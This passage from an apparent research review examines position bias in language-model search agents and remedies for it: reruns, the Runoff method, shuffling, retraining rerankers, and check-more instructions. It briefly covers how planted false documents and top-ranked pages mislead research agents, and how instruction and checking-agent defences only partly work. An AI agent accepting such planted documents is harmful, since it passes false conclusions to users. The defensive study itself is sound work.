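A better search tool doesn't stop an agent from favouring the top result. The most direct remedy is to run the whole task twice, with the results in different orders, and compare the answers. In the invented 200-question swap test used earlier to explain the paired contrast, this would flag the 42 questions whose outcome depended on the order but miss the 44 that the agent got wrong both times. It also doubles the computation, and the agent still has to resolve any disagreement, for example by looking for a third source.

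A developer can also repeat a single choice instead of the whole task. In *Consider, Then Choose*, Huang, Teng and colleagues (2026) tested ways to do this with language models that pick one option from a list in a single step, without writing any reasoning.

Averaging the model's probabilities over every possible order of the list would remove the effect of order, but it would take far too many calls. The usual compromise is to average over rotations of the list, which takes ten calls for ten options. Rotation doesn't fully remove the effect, because the original list still determines which ten orders the model sees.

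Scoring each option separately removes position bias, because the model answers a yes-or-no question about one option at a time and there is no list. But the model also can't compare the options, and its accuracy falls.

Huang and colleagues combine the two approaches in a method called Runoff:

1. Score each option separately and convert the scores into probabilities.
2. Keep the smallest group of top options that holds at least 99% of the probability, with a minimum of three.
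3. List these finalists from highest to lowest score, and rotate that list so that each finalist appears once in every position.
4. Average the model's probabilities over the rotations and choose the winner.

The calculation does not use the original order. The table gives averages for two open models on five sets of questions. It also lists the number of calls, assuming ten options, four finalists and a separate call for each question to the model.

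| Method | Model calls | Accuracy | Answers changed by shuffling |
|---|---|---|---|
| One list | 1 | 68.3% | 18.6% |
| Average over rotations | 10 | 70.3% | 9.3% |
| Score each option separately | 10 | 63.3% | 0% |
| Runoff | 14 | 69.0% | 0% |

Runoff's calls are shorter. With ten options, the model reads 100 option entries under rotation and 26 under Runoff with four finalists (ten on their own and four lists of four). Someone running an open model can also process Runoff's calls in two batches. With 20 options, Runoff took 77 milliseconds per question on one model, compared with 308 for rotation. With three to six options, it was slightly slower than rotation.

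Order mattered most when the model was unsure. For one model choosing among 20 options, shuffling them changed about 7% of answers when the separate scores gave the top option at least 99.9% of the probability, and more than a third when they gave it less than 80%. This fits the idea that models use order mainly to break ties. Surprisingly, rearranging only the options the model had practically ruled out changed about as many answers as rearranging the three favourites. Runoff therefore removes the weak options before the final comparison.

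Runoff hasn't been tested on search results. The closest test was on a computer-use agent that chooses which item on the screen to click. Runoff raised the number of tasks completed, out of 316, from 21 to 27 with one model and from 9 to 14 with another.

The number of calls Runoff needs could be a problem for a search agent. Tongyi-DeepResearch averaged about 17 searches per question in the runs by Zhou and colleagues, so using Runoff to choose from each list would take about 240 calls instead of 17, although most would be short. Runoff would also have to cover the final answer, because an agent that has opened two contradictory pages may still favour the one it read first.

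Averaging can also happen inside the model. *Stable-RAG* (2026) runs a model on the same documents in several orders, groups its internal states, and produces an answer from the centre of a group. It then trains the model on these answers so that it responds consistently. The paper found that reordering five documents changed the model's answers even when the document containing the answer always came first, so moving the best page to the top isn't enough to make an answer stable.

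### Shuffling once or hiding the rank

Shuffling the results once before the agent sees them needs no extra model calls. It stops any particular page from consistently benefiting from its position, so a manipulator gains less by getting a page ranked first. But the agent can still favour whichever page lands first after the shuffle.

*Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (2026) measured position bias by estimating how much each piece of evidence contributed to a model's answer. On ambiguous questions with up to four pieces of evidence in shuffled order, the first piece still accounted for 59% of the total contribution in Llama 3.1 8B and 55% in GPT-OSS-20B. Shuffling randomized which piece of evidence benefited from coming first, but it didn't remove the bias.

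Removing the rank numbers would help an agent that responds to the numbers, but the results still have to appear in some order, and an agent may respond to that too. Developers also can't rely on telling the agent to ignore position, since that instruction barely changed shopping agents' choices.

### Training a model to depend less on order

In *LLM-based Listwise Reranking under the Effect of Positional Bias*, Qiao, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to reorder search results while relying less on their original order. They shuffled and rotated the training lists so that each passage appeared in many positions. They also borrowed propensity weighting from click correction. They measured how often an existing model moved a passage from each input position to each output position, then gave the rarer moves more weight in training.

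When the researchers shuffled the input, their model's average ranking score on ten collections fell from 52.4 to 52.0, while that of a comparable model without these measures fell from 51.6 to 49.8. Training took about seven hours on four graphics processors, and the trained model counters position bias without extra calls.

Other researchers change the model's design or add a penalty for inconsistent answers. *Ranked by Position* (2026) reports that both work in language models that recommend products or other items. But Huang and colleagues note that designs that isolate the options from each other tend to lose accuracy, for the same reason that scoring the options separately does.

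Developers should measure an LLM reranker's position bias on individual lists as well as on average. Bito, Ren and He (2026) found in *Position Bias Undermines Preference Consistency in Listwise LLM-Based Reranking* that a model can show little position bias on average and still change its preferences when the items are reordered. For example, it might favour the first item in half of its lists and the last item in the other half.

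### Telling the agent to check more

Giving an agent instructions takes fewer resources than retraining it. Xiao and Yu tested whether two instructions could counter a wrong initial hypothesis, but did not test them against the effect of result order. In their test, the user asked a question, suggested a wrong answer, and asked the agent to check it. Under one instruction, the agent had to search for evidence against its leading hypothesis before answering. Under the other, it had to open at least one source supporting each candidate answer it had seen.

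The table shows the change in percentage points compared with no added instruction. "Opened" refers to trials in which the agent opened a page that contradicted the user's suggestion.

| Model | Search against hypothesis: opened / correct | Read both sides: opened / correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | +34.0 / +30.0 | +20.0 / +16.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +39.5 / +40.0 | +21.0 / +21.0 |
| Qwen3-Next | +22.5 / +23.0 | +4.0 / +1.5 |
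| GLM-5 | +1.5 / +30.1 | +0.5 / +11.2 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | +7.0 / −10.5 | +4.0 / −12.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +0.5 / −1.0 | −1.0 / −2.0 |

The instructions helped the two GPT models a lot, apparently by getting them to find and open pages they would otherwise have missed. GLM-5 became much more accurate while opening hardly any more of these pages, so the instructions must have changed how it used the evidence. MiniMax opened slightly more of them and became less accurate. The instructions made little difference to Sonnet 4.6, which the wrong suggestion hadn't clearly harmed.

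We don't know whether the same instructions would reduce the effect of result order, and the answer may depend on the model. An instruction to read both sides might help Claude Opus 5, whose mistakes in the earlier swap test seemed to come from which results it opened. It seems less likely to help MiniMax, which already read both sides in most cases.

Zhu and colleagues tested two defences against false documents, using the deep research program DeerFlow with three language models. One was an instruction to treat information as unverified until a primary source or independent evidence supported it. The other was a second agent that searched again and checked the finished report claim by claim. These tests didn't vary the order of results either.

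| Defence | Reports endorsing the false conclusion (range across models) |
|---|---|
| None | 60–76% |
| Instruction | 37–57% |
| Checking agent | 20–58% |
| Both | 15–62% |

Both defences helped every model, but much of the problem remained. With Intern-S1-Pro, using both together was worse than using either alone (62% compared with 57% and 58%). The checking agent searched the same collection, so it could find the false documents again and accept them. A checker that uses the same search tool may have the same ranking problem, and a different tool might make it more independent.

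### What shuffling throws away

The main objection to ignoring rank is that a good ranking contains useful information. Suppose one of ten results has the answer, that result is ranked first in half of all searches, and the snippets give no hint of which one it is. An agent that can open only one page will find the answer half the time if it opens the top result, but only a tenth of the time if the results are shuffled beforehand.

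The model trained by Qiao and colleagues has a mild form of this drawback. It did better than its rivals when the relevant passage was further down the list, but worse when the passage was in the first three positions. A search tool that usually gets the order right will often put the relevant passage in those positions.

Rank can be useful for deciding which results to open, but much less useful for deciding what to believe. An agent with a small budget could open results from the top down, then compare contradictory pages ignoring their order. If the text didn't settle the matter, the agent could treat rank as separate evidence, weighted by how often that search tool puts the right page first in such disputes.

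*OpenDecoder* (2026) gives a model separate indicators of each document's quality and shuffles the documents during training, which encourages the model to use those indicators instead of position. But the earlier experiment with word-matching scores showed that separate scores don't always help. The weight on rank would therefore have to come from testing each search tool on questions where its results disagree.
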